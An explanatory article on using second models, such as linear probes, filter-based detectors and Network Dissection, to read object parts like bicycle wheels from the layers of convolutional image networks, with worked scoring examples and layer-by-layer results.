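# Reading object parts from the layers of a convolutional network with a second model

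## What a second model reads inside a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network turns the pixels of an image into a list of scores, usually one for each kind of object it has to distinguish. It computes the scores in stages, called layers, and each layer calculates new numbers from those produced by the layer below. Engineers set the weights in these calculations by training the network on labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each label only names an object, so a photograph of a bicycle has no markings to show where the wheels are.

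Even so, the numbers inside a trained network may carry information about parts, since parts are good clues to the object. A part here is a region of an object that people have a name for, such as a wheel or an ear. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) objected that early claims to this effect rested mostly on casual inspection of a few images. A more careful method is to freeze the trained network (the target network), record its internal activations, and train a second model, the decoder, to predict parts from the activations of one layer at a time.

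### One bicycle, five layers

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is small enough to follow by hand. It has five convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers that combine the convolutional features into class scores.

Layer 1 holds 96 filters, each a small grid of learned weights that covers 11 by 11 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The results form a grid called the filter's activation map, also known as a feature map. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, the map of a filter that responds to vertical edges has high values along the upright tube of the frame and at the left and right extremes of each tyre, and values near zero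 over a blank wall.

The 256 filters of layer 2 slide over the 96 maps of layer 1 rather than the pixels, so a layer-2 filter can combine edges at several angles into a curve, such as a stretch of tyre. Layers 3 and 4 have 384 filters each, and layer 5 has 256. The filters in these three layers are all 3 by 3, and each layer works on the maps of the layer before it.

The region of the image that can affect an activation is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. With two stacked 3 by 3 filters, each activation depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the map below them, and with three, on a 7 by 7 patch. The maps also shrink with depth, so one step across a late map spans many pixels of the image. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that by layer 5 the receptive field covers most of the object. In their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) add that the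 region with a real effect on an activation is smaller than the filter sizes imply.

Some late filters look like part detectors. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that unit 246 of an object classifier detects bicycle wheels. But the unit's receptive field covers much more than the wheel, so a high activation gives only a rough location and no outline. Many late filters are less specific, and Zhang and Zhu describe some that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. Information about a wheel may be in one filter or spread over dozens, and a decoder can use either. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides the field's methods into those that explain single neurons or filters and those that explain whole layers.

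### The decoder

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a formal set-up that was meant for language models and carries over to images with a change of letters. Let f be the target network and x an image. The activations at layer l are

$$h_l = f_l(x).$$

For AlexNet's layer 5, h₅ is a stack of 256 small maps. A second set of images comes with part labels y, which f never had in training. The decoder g takes h_l and outputs a guess at y. Its training adjusts only its own parameters θ:

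$$\hat\theta_l = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_l(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

where the loss 𝓛 measures how far a guess is from the label. The weights of f stay fixed throughout. The researcher then scores g on images that it has not met, and repeats the procedure with a fresh decoder at the next layer. The scores in order of depth make up a layer profile. Belinkov stresses that each score depends on four things: the decoder, the target network, the data that trained the network and the data that trained the decoder. A score of 60 at layer 4 is never a property of layer 4 alone.

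The output of g depends on the question. It can be a class, either for the whole picture ("there is a wheel") or for each position on the map. It can be a box, given as four numbers for the position and size of a rectangle around the wheel. Or it can be a mask, which marks each pixel as part of the wheel or not.

The simplest decoder is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) define in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as softmax(Wh + b). The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label, adds a constant, and converts the results into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points without disturbing anything. Linear probes are also practical to train because the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

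Some early layers of Inception v3, a larger network from Google, output a few million numbers per image, so a single probe there would need gigabytes of weights. Alain and Bengio reduce the size by keeping a random subset of the activations or by pooling each map into one number. Pooling does little harm for object classes. It matters more for parts, because a pooled map can still show that a wheel is present but not where it is.

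### Labels and scores

Three datasets supply most of the part labels. *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced PASCAL-Part, which adds masks of object parts to the photographs of an older benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2010. The parts of a bicycle, for example, are the wheels, chain wheel, handlebar, saddle and headlight. Broden, from Bau and colleagues, merges PASCAL-Part with four other collections so that one test covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts and whole scenes. It drops distinctions such as left and right. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) describes CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It marks 15 parts on each bird as points and records whether each part is visible.

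Caltech warns on the CUB dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a decoder's test photographs may include some that the frozen network was trained on.

Researchers score a predicted box or mask by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true one divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the true box around a wheel is 40 by 40 pixels and the decoder's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the decoder's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 800/2,400, or 0.33. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in counting a part as found when the IoU is at least 0.4, so only the first box would count.

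Bau and colleagues use the same ratio differently. They add up the shared pixels over the whole dataset, and divide by the combined pixels over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

where M_k(x) is the region in which filter k responds strongly and L_c(x) is the labelled region of concept c. Their bar for calling a filter a detector is 0.04. That looks absurdly low beside 0.4, but the two numbers measure different things. A filter pays here for every wheel it misses and for every strong response elsewhere, across the whole collection.

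IoU is used to decide whether a single box is right, while average precision (AP) scores a whole list of boxes ranked by confidence. Suppose the test images contain two wheels and the decoder proposes four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, they are right, wrong, right, wrong. At the first correct box, 1 of 1 proposals is right, and at the second, 2 of 3 are. The AP is the mean of 1 and 2/3, about 0.83. If the order were wrong, right, wrong, right, the AP would be the mean of 1/2 and 2/4, which is 0.5. A wheel that no box on the list matches counts as zero in the mean. Papers often multiply AP by 100 and report its mean over all part classes as mAP.

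Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched each layer of an AlexNet for the single filter that best detects the bicycle wheel, using a small regression to turn filter responses into boxes. The best filter reached an AP of 14.2 at layer 1, then 41.4, 49.2, 60.0 and 57.1 at layers 2 to 5. This layer profile is fairly typical in that most of the increase comes early.

### Three claims that one good score might support

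Researchers can draw several conclusions from a decoder that finds wheels well at layer 4, and they do not always distinguish between them. Belinkov complains that they often use words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

The most modest conclusion is that the part is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of decoder predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline. How impressive a score is depends on that baseline. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. If 85% of the test images contain a wheel, a decoder that always answers "wheel" scores 85, so 87.8 is only 2.8 points above this baseline.

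Showing that training made the part decodable also requires an untrained baseline, which is the same decoder on a network of the same design with random weights. Alain and Bengio put linear probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a ReLU therefore already rearrange an image in ways that help a linear classifier.

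A decoder's score cannot establish that the network uses the part information to name the object, because g is added after f has finished training and has no role in f's prediction. Lee and colleagues warn that the probe may detect only a correlation between the activations and the concept. Zhang and Zhu report an example from face recognition. A network that judged whether a person was wearing lipstick relied on features elsewhere in the face, so masking the mouth or pasting in another one hardly changed the score. A decoder might still have found the mouth in that network's activations. To show that a network uses part information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and observe the output.

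A network's use of information also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find it, because later layers may have to process the information further before it becomes easy to read.

### Why a rising profile does not mean more information

Suppose linear probes for "wheel" get better from layer 1 to layer 5. The natural reading is that layer 5 contains more information about wheels. It can't. The network computes layer 5 from layer 4, layer 4 from layer 3, and so on down to the pixels, and at no point does it get a second look at the photograph. Information theory has a theorem for this, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

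$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where I, the mutual information, counts how many bits one variable gives about another. With the part label y at the head of the chain, I(y; h₅) ≤ I(y; h₄) ≤ … ≤ I(y; x). On this measure the raw pixels are at least as good as any layer, always.

Alain and Bengio started from the observation that a representation can contain information without making it easy to use. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a printout of an image file's code. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help a person escape in time. They argue that a classifier must similarly convert the image into a form that its last layer, a linear classifier, can use. Training directly encourages linear separability only at that last layer, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

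Their main finding is that the by-product appears with surprising regularity. They used ResNet-50, a network with sixteen blocks of layers, trained on ImageNet. After each block, they fitted a linear probe for the 1,000 object classes. The probe's error was 0.99 at the input, barely better than guessing, then 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, at a point where the feature maps shrink and their number doubles.

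The drop in error may partly reflect the size of the probes' input, which after pooling was 256 activations in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. A probe with more inputs can fit the data more closely. But input size cannot explain all of the drop, because the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 among the six blocks that all have 1,024 maps. The trend was the same on Inception v3, where Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. They admit that this was not quite fair, since 1,000 is a quarter of the activations at some points and a tiny fraction at others.

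A toy case shows how a probe's accuracy can improve while the information does not. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is 1 when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe predicts 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. Getting both positive cases right requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Getting both negative cases right requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right. The best possible score is 3 out of 4, which the rule a + b > 0.5 achieves.

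Suppose the network adds one more layer with two activations, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and a new probe reads h₁ − 2h₂.

| a | b | Label | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The new probe classifies all four cases correctly, even though the new layer holds less information than the old one. The new layer gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so nothing above it can recover which of the two activations was on. It carries 1.5 bits in total, compared with 2 in the old layer, but both layers fully determine the label.

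What changed is access, and access always means access for some particular reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a measure. Fix a family 𝒱 of decoders, for example all linear probes. Let H_𝒱(y) be the lowest average log loss that the family can reach without any input, and H_𝒱(y | h) the lowest it can reach with h as input. The usable information is the difference:

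$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y) - H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid h).$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes, it rises from 0 bits to 1 in the toy case. It starts at 0, even though a linear probe can get 3 of the 4 cases right, because a probe on a and b minimises log loss by setting both weights to zero and always predicting one half. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

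They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about words, since the inequality applies to mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that processing can increase. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", and for layer profiles the observer is the decoder.

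A weak decoder is better than a strong one for finding out what the layers contribute. In the toy case, a decoder with two ReLU units of its own could compute h₁ and h₂ directly from a and b, and would get all four cases right a layer earlier. Its score would no longer show whether the network or the decoder had done the computation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) names this as a main worry about large probes, which may "learn the task" by themselves. Control tasks, which give the decoder arbitrary labels to learn, measure how far this goes. Belinkov also reports the contrary view, from Pimentel and colleagues, that one should use the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information. That is correct as a point about information, but an ideal probe of that kind would do at least as well on raw pixels as on any layer, so its score could only stay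 level or fall from one layer to the next.

Part profiles are harder to interpret than the ones Alain and Bengio measured. Their profiles used the classes that the network was trained to predict, so training pushed the last layer to separate them. Nothing pushes the last layer to keep wheels separate from frames, so a part may well become easier to read over some layers and then harder in later ones. When a profile falls, the network may have discarded the information or kept it in a form that the decoder cannot use, and the score does not distinguish the two.

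For the bicycle wheel, which layer scores higher depends on whether the detector uses one filter or several. With the best single filter, layer 4 scored 60.0 and layer 5 scored 57.1. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues let the detector combine several filters, layer 5 gained 6.1 points and layer 4 gained none, which put layer 5 ahead. Both tests used the same network and photographs.

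## Scoring single filters as part detectors

The most direct way to look for a wheel detector inside a network is to check whether a single filter responds to wheels and to little else. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tried this for 105 parts of 16 object classes from PASCAL-Part, after merging labels such as front and back wheels and dropping parts that were tiny or rare. Their main target network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then to detect the objects of PASCAL VOC. The second round of training used a box around each object, but neither round used part labels.

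### From a peak to a box

A filter outputs a map, but part labels are boxes, so the decoder has to convert the map into boxes. It first treats every local peak in the map, however weak, as a detection, with the peak's height as its confidence. The peak's receptive field gives an initial box. This box usually fits the part poorly because it is always square, is far larger than an ear or a paw at layer 5, and may not be centered on the part.

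A linear regression then corrects the box. Its input, γ, is a list of 11 numbers: the coordinates c_x and c_y of the receptive field's centre, and the nine activations in the 3 by 3 patch of the map around the peak. The corrected box has its centre at (b_x, b_y), width b_w and height b_h, where

$$b_x = c_x + w_x\cdot\gamma,\quad b_y = c_y + w_y\cdot\gamma,\quad b_w = w_w\cdot\gamma,\quad b_h = w_h\cdot\gamma.$$

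Each w is a set of 11 learned weights, and each pairing of a filter with a part has its own four sets, or 44 weights. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fit these weights using peaks that fall inside a true box for the part, giving stronger peaks more influence. They then delete duplicate boxes and compute the AP.

One filter may respond only to wheels seen from the side, so a genetic algorithm also searches for groups of filters that do better together. A group's detections are all the boxes from all its filters. With 256 filters, there are far too many possible groups to try them all, so the algorithm starts from 200 random groups of about five filters each. It scores every group by its AP, and for 100 generations it keeps, mixes and randomly alters the better ones.

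At layer 5, the search selected about 19 filters per part and raised the mean AP to 24.2, from 19.0 for the best single filter. Taking the same number of top-ranked filters gave 18.8, slightly worse than using one. The top filters tend to detect the same easy wheels, and each adds its own false positives. Using all 256 filters together gave a mean AP of only 9.2.

### Layer profiles

These are the APs for the selected groups of filters, averaged over all 105 parts and for four parts separately:

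| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 105 parts | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Horse's torso | 49.6 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The mean score rises at every layer, as does the score for the bicycle wheel. For a person's head at layer 5, the search selected a single filter, which scores 58.2, and adding others does not improve the score.

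The cat's eye, by contrast, is easiest to find at layers 2 and 3, and most of its score is gone by layer 4. This may be because an eye is a small dark blob, which a layer-2 filter can match at about the right size, while one step across a layer-5 map may skip the whole eye. Later layers might also merge the eye into a filter for the whole face, where this decoder could not separate it. Even the eye's best score, 12.0, is poor, so no single filter detects it well at any layer.

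AP is generally low for small parts. Across the 105 parts, AP at layer 5 correlates at 0.7 with the part's size relative to its object.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained in other ways and on VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. For VGG-16, the columns below refer to the last layer of the third, fourth and fifth blocks.

| Network and training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
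|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scenes only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, object detection from scratch | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The AlexNet in the second row was trained only to classify objects. Its scores are within a point of the first row's at every layer, so the first network's extra training on object boxes explains very little of the result.

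VGG-16's scores start lower and rise more steeply. Six convolutional layers follow its third block, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that a deeper network can form part filters later.

Training on scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, gives an almost flat profile. The proposed explanation is that a network learns parts to the degree that its task requires them, and a beach can be recognised from water and sky. The AlexNet trained from scratch for detection also ends at 18, probably because PASCAL VOC has too few images to train a network of that size.

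The list includes no untrained baseline. Two networks trained very differently both finish near 18, which may mean that a good part of that figure has little to do with training.

### How much of the score belongs to the decoder

At layer 5, the best single filters have a mean AP of 6.1 without the regression and 19.0 with it. Part of this gain is fair, because a filter that always fires just above the wheel has located the wheel, and shifting its box down only corrects for the offset.

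But the regression also takes the peak's position as input, and position is unusually informative in this experiment. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues crop each photograph to the true box around the object, add a thin margin, and warp the crop to a fixed size. Every horse therefore fills the frame, and its torso is nearly always in the middle.

The layer-1 scores give an idea of how much the regression helps. A layer-1 filter covers far too small a patch of the image to recognise a torso, yet with the regression the best one scores 48.7 on the horse's torso, 43.1 on the cow's, and 73.0 on the body of a bottle. Without the regression, layer-1 filters score zero on both torsos. Nearly all of the 48.7 must therefore come from enlarging boxes around edges and from torsos appearing in predictable places. Spurious cues like these are a problem for probes in general.

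With an IoU threshold of 0.4, such guesses are more likely to count as correct for large parts. Suppose a torso is 120 by 80 pixels and the decoder's box has the right size but is off by 30 pixels horizontally and 15 vertically. The overlap is 90 × 65 = 5,850 pixels out of a combined 13,350, so the IoU is 0.44 and the box counts as correct. For an ear of 20 by 20 pixels, a box of the right size that is 10 pixels off to one side has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as wrong. Large parts tolerate larger errors in position, which may account for some of the correlation between AP and size.

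Without an untrained baseline, layer 1 can serve as a rough substitute. Between layer 1 and layer 5, AP rises by 23 points for the horse's torso, 48 for the bicycle wheel and 52 for the person's head. The crops and the form of the regression are the same at all five layers, so layout explains the starting level much better than the rise. The comparison is imperfect because early maps are finer and probably produce more stray peaks, which would lower their AP. Still, the wheel and the head are far better evidence for part filters than the torso, even though the torso scores highest.

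Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also computed the AP on the same photographs they used to fit the regressions and choose the filters, and the network had trained on those photographs too. They did this on purpose, to give parts every chance of being detected. The scores are therefore more useful as a generous upper limit than as an estimate for new photographs.

The genetic algorithm is the step most likely to overfit, because it picks groups of filters by the same score that the tables report. But having more filters to choose from cannot fully explain the gains from the search, since layers 3 and 4 have more filters than layer 5 yet gain less (2.6 and 3.3 points, against 5.2). Ten runs of the search for the car wheel gave almost identical APs, which rules out luck in the search but not overfitting to the photographs.

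### How many parts, and how many filters

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call a part "emergent" if its best group of layer-5 filters has an AP above 30. By this rule, 34 of the 105 parts emerge, mostly large ones such as torsos or distinctive ones such as wheels. If the group instead has to find more than half of all instances of the part, 71 emerge. This second rule ignores false alarms, so a group that fired all over the image would pass it for every part. The difference between the two counts therefore comes largely from parts whose filters respond to the part but also to many other things.

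Two expert annotators also checked how many filters respond to any part, including those that PASCAL-Part leaves out, such as a car's door handle. They looked at all 256 layer-5 filters once for each of the 16 object classes. For each filter and class, they saw the ten images with the highest activations, with the active regions highlighted, and decided whether at least seven showed the same thing. On average, 7% of the filters matched a part of the class, 3% matched background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, often a colour or a piece of a part. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could name. One filter responded to wheels in cars, legs in cows and paws in cats.

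By this human test, 59 of the annotated parts emerge, compared with 34 by AP. The lower figure deserves more trust. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why ratings of the top images are too lenient. If a filter fires on pets and raters see only the images on which it fires, the label "animal" fits all of them and scores as well as "pet", even though the filter ignores bears and flamingos. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for mistakes of this kind. Ratings of top images failed, while IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to AP, passed.

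*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. A person who saw only those images would call it a butterfly detector, but 72 of the 1,241 monarch images in the full set left its activation at exactly zero.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then tested which filters matter for naming the object. They set the map of one layer-5 filter to zero, measured how far the score for the correct class fell, and repeated this for every filter. Only about 9 of the 256 filters had an unusually large effect for any given class. The average class score was 69.2. Removing those 9 filters together cut it by 48.6 points, while removing all the others cut it by 28.8. Of the filters with unusually large effects, 40% had matched a part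 in the human test, compared with 7% of filters overall.

This is the most suggestive result in the study, but the two measurements are not independent. A filter that hardly responds to cats cannot contribute much to the cat score, and its top ten cat images will probably look like noise to an annotator. Some of the difference between 7% and 40% would therefore appear even if the network did not rely on parts in particular.

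Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part in the photographs and found that parts whose loss hurt the class score more also had higher APs, with a correlation of 0.65. However, larger parts tend to have both higher APs and more effect on the score. Size has a correlation of 0.87 with the damage to the score and, as mentioned, 0.7 with AP. These three figures imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between damage and AP when size is held constant. Size can't explain some exceptions, such as the person's head and the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes, which are fairly small and still reach APs of around 60.

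### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues removed the trained decoder altogether. Network Dissection has no regression and no search for groups, and it uses uncropped photographs, so a filter gets no help with the location or shape of the part. For each filter k, the method finds a threshold T_k that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole Broden collection:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

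It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, marks the region where the activation exceeds the threshold T_k, and computes the dataset-wide IoU between that region and every concept in Broden. It labels the filter with the best-matching concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04.

To see how strict that bar is, suppose wheels cover 1% of all pixels, the filter marks 0.5%, and the two overlap on 0.06%. The IoU is 0.06/(1 + 0.5 − 0.06), or just under 0.042, so the filter counts as a wheel detector. Yet only 12% of the region it marks is wheel, and it misses 94% of the wheel area. Marking pixels at random would give an overlap of 0.005%, so the filter does twelve times better than chance. A label from Network Dissection is therefore good evidence that a filter prefers a part, but poor evidence that it detects the part in the everyday sense.

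Gale and colleagues found the same for whole objects. They took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and looked at the 60 ImageNet images that activated each unit most. No unit had buses in 75% of its images, the share that earlier work had required of an object detector. This test is slightly too strict, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labeled as something else counts as an error.

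The 0.5% threshold also affects the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the method, shows one unit that prefers paintings and another that prefers horses. With a looser threshold, both match "brown" best.

Zhou and colleagues count the labelled units at each layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, including only units whose descriptions human raters had accepted. They find no part units at layers 1 and 2, and 13, 17 and 16 at layers 3, 4 and 5. Object units are far more common, with 109, 127 and 114 at the same three layers. Each unit gets only its highest-scoring label, so one that scores 0.05 for "wheel" and 0.06 for "car" is counted as an object unit, which makes parts look scarcer than they are. The network also had to recognise scenes, for which whole objects are better clues than their parts.

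The number of part units levels off after layer 3, while the average precision (AP) scores reported by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues keep rising to layer 5. But the scores for their scene-trained AlexNet were almost flat over the same layers, so the two methods roughly agree when the networks are trained similarly.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a VGG-16 trained on scenes, this time counting how many different concepts had a matching unit. Units in the first layer of the last block matched 25 kinds of part and 28 kinds of object. Two layers later, at the end of the block, units matched 22 kinds of part and 51 kinds of object. The drop from 25 to 22 is weak evidence that parts peak before objects do, as one would expect if the network assembled objects from parts. The "parts" here also include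 the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects, and the masks came from another neural network whose mean IoU on parts was 28.8%.

More recent labelling methods work without masks. CLIP-Dissect needs only a set of images and a list of words. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies it to a ResNet and to vision transformers (a newer type of image network), and adds a cut-off because not every neuron has a clear label. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes other methods that generate a phrase from a unit's highest-activating images. These methods widen the vocabulary well beyond Broden's 234 kinds of part. They help less with telling a part from its object, because a label for a whole image doesn't indicate where anything is, and a photograph that contains a bicycle nearly always contains a bicycle wheel too.

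### Rotating a layer

Every method so far assumes that single filters are the right things to examine. An earlier study cast doubt on this by reporting that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, a filter that detects wheels would not be special, because almost any weighted sum of filters would match something.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters are more interpretable than random mixtures of filters. They took the 256 activations at each position of layer 5 in a scene-trained AlexNet and multiplied them by a random orthogonal matrix Q. This rotation makes each new unit a mixture of all the old ones but preserves all distances and angles between activation vectors. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random mixtures were as interpretable as filters. Partial rotations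 produced smaller drops.

The rotation takes nothing away from the network's ability to classify. If g stands for the layers above layer 5 and h for the original activations, the rotated activations are r = Qh, and

$$g(Q^{\mathsf T} r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} Q h) = g(h).$$

A network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as the original network. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the upper layers could learn to work with rotated activations directly. They retrained the three fully connected layers of a similar AlexNet once on the original activations, which gave 51.9% accuracy, and once on rotated ones, which gave 51.7%.

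Suppose a wheel filter has response w and an ear filter has response e. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units, u = (w + e)/√2 and v = (e − w)/√2. The unit u responds to both wheels and ears, while v responds to ears and is negative for wheels. Neither unit responds to wheels alone, so Network Dissection would no longer find a wheel filter. But w = (u − v)/√2, so a linear probe can recover the wheel filter's response exactly. A linear probe can undo any rotation this way, so its best possible score does not change.

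The experiment is evidence that training tends to align some concepts with single filters far more often than chance would, which justifies examining filters. However, the number of part filters does not measure how much part information a layer holds, because the number can fall by 80% while the information stays the same. The network's own filters may also not be the best directions to examine. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) searches for a rotation that makes the units easier to interpret.

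### What a single-filter test misses

Scoring single filters mainly misses parts that a layer represents only through several filters at once. The genetic algorithm recovers some of these, but it can only pool boxes. In the example above, it could use the boxes from u, which mark both wheels and ears, but it couldn't use v to cancel the ears. The 34 emergent parts are those that a very limited method can find with generous help from the crops and the training images. Layer 5 may represent other parts just as well, through combinations of filters that this method cannot form.

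Zhou and colleagues list further limitations. A unit can respond to something Broden has no label for, such as the corner of a room, or to something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. The unit's enlarged map can also be a few pixels out of place, which would matter much more for an eye than for a torso.

A second model that can subtract one filter's activation from another's has to learn a weight for each filter, as Net2Vec does for every concept in Broden.

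## Linear classifiers and segmenters trained on each layer

Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, fitted linear classifiers to all five convolutional layers of a network almost identical to AlexNet to test whether a network trained to name whole photographs could locate anything precisely. Many researchers doubted this at the time because the late filters in such a network respond to large areas of the image.

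### Naming a point and finding it

Their labels were keypoints, single points such as a cat's nose or left eye that annotators had marked on photographs of the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC 2011. For each keypoint, Long and colleagues took the activations of all the filters at the nearest position on the map, which at layer 4 gives a column of 384 numbers. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) for each kind of keypoint. An SVM is a linear probe whose weights separate positive from negative examples by the widest possible margin. The predicted kind is the one whose SVM gives the highest score.

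Averaged over the 20 classes, the SVMs classified 20% of keypoints correctly from layer 1, and 47, 54, 56 and 54% from layers 2 to 5. The baseline was SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed method that divides an image patch into a grid of cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The same kind of SVM, trained on SIFT features, classified 45, 50, 51, 48 and 44% of keypoints correctly with patch radii of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 pixels.

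The best layer scores only 5 points above the best SIFT setting, and layer 2 scores below it. A linear decoder can reach most of the best layer's 56% from edge directions alone, so that score is not strong evidence by itself that the network had learned parts. The lead depends heavily on the class. The best layer beats the best SIFT setting by 15 points for cats, 13 for dogs and 10 for birds, but SIFT is ahead by a point or two for bicycles, cars, chairs, tables, trains and televisions. Bicycle wheels give some of the highest scores in single-filter tests, yet the decoder identifies bicycle keypoints slightly better from SIFT (54%) than from any layer (53%).

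The comparison slightly favors SIFT because a SIFT patch can be centered exactly on the keypoint. Columns at layers 3 to 5 are 16 pixels apart, so the nearest one may be up to 8 pixels off in each direction.

Naming a given point is also much easier than finding it. The decoder only had to choose between keypoints and was never given patches of grass or plain fur. To find a cat's left eye in a 500 by 500 pixel crop, a decoder has to pick it out from roughly 30 by 30 positions on the layer-5 map. If 1% of the other positions score higher than the eye, there are about nine of them, and any one can make the prediction wrong.

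Long and colleagues also tried this harder task. They cropped each object to its true bounding box, enlarged the crop to 500 by 500 pixels, and described each position by a 3 by 3 block of layer-5 columns, or 2,304 numbers. A linear SVM for each keypoint scored every position, and the highest-scoring position was the prediction. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a tenth of the box's longer side from the true keypoint. They correctly located 33.3% of keypoints with layer-5 features and 15.7% with SIFT.

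The network's lead is therefore far larger here than in the naming test, where layer 5 was 3 points ahead. A plausible reason is that many background patches have the same edges as an eye or a paw, and layer 5 is better at ruling them out. SIFT did better only on chairs (11.3% against 8.9%).

Both scores rose when the decoder also received a rough guess at the location. For each test image, Long and colleagues found the most similar training image and favoured positions near the same keypoint there. This raised layer 5's score to 42.5% and nearly doubled SIFT's, to 28.4%. The higher SIFT score partly depends on the network, because they used its late activations to choose the similar image. They tested only layer 5 in this way, so the results don't show how well keypoints can be found from other layers.

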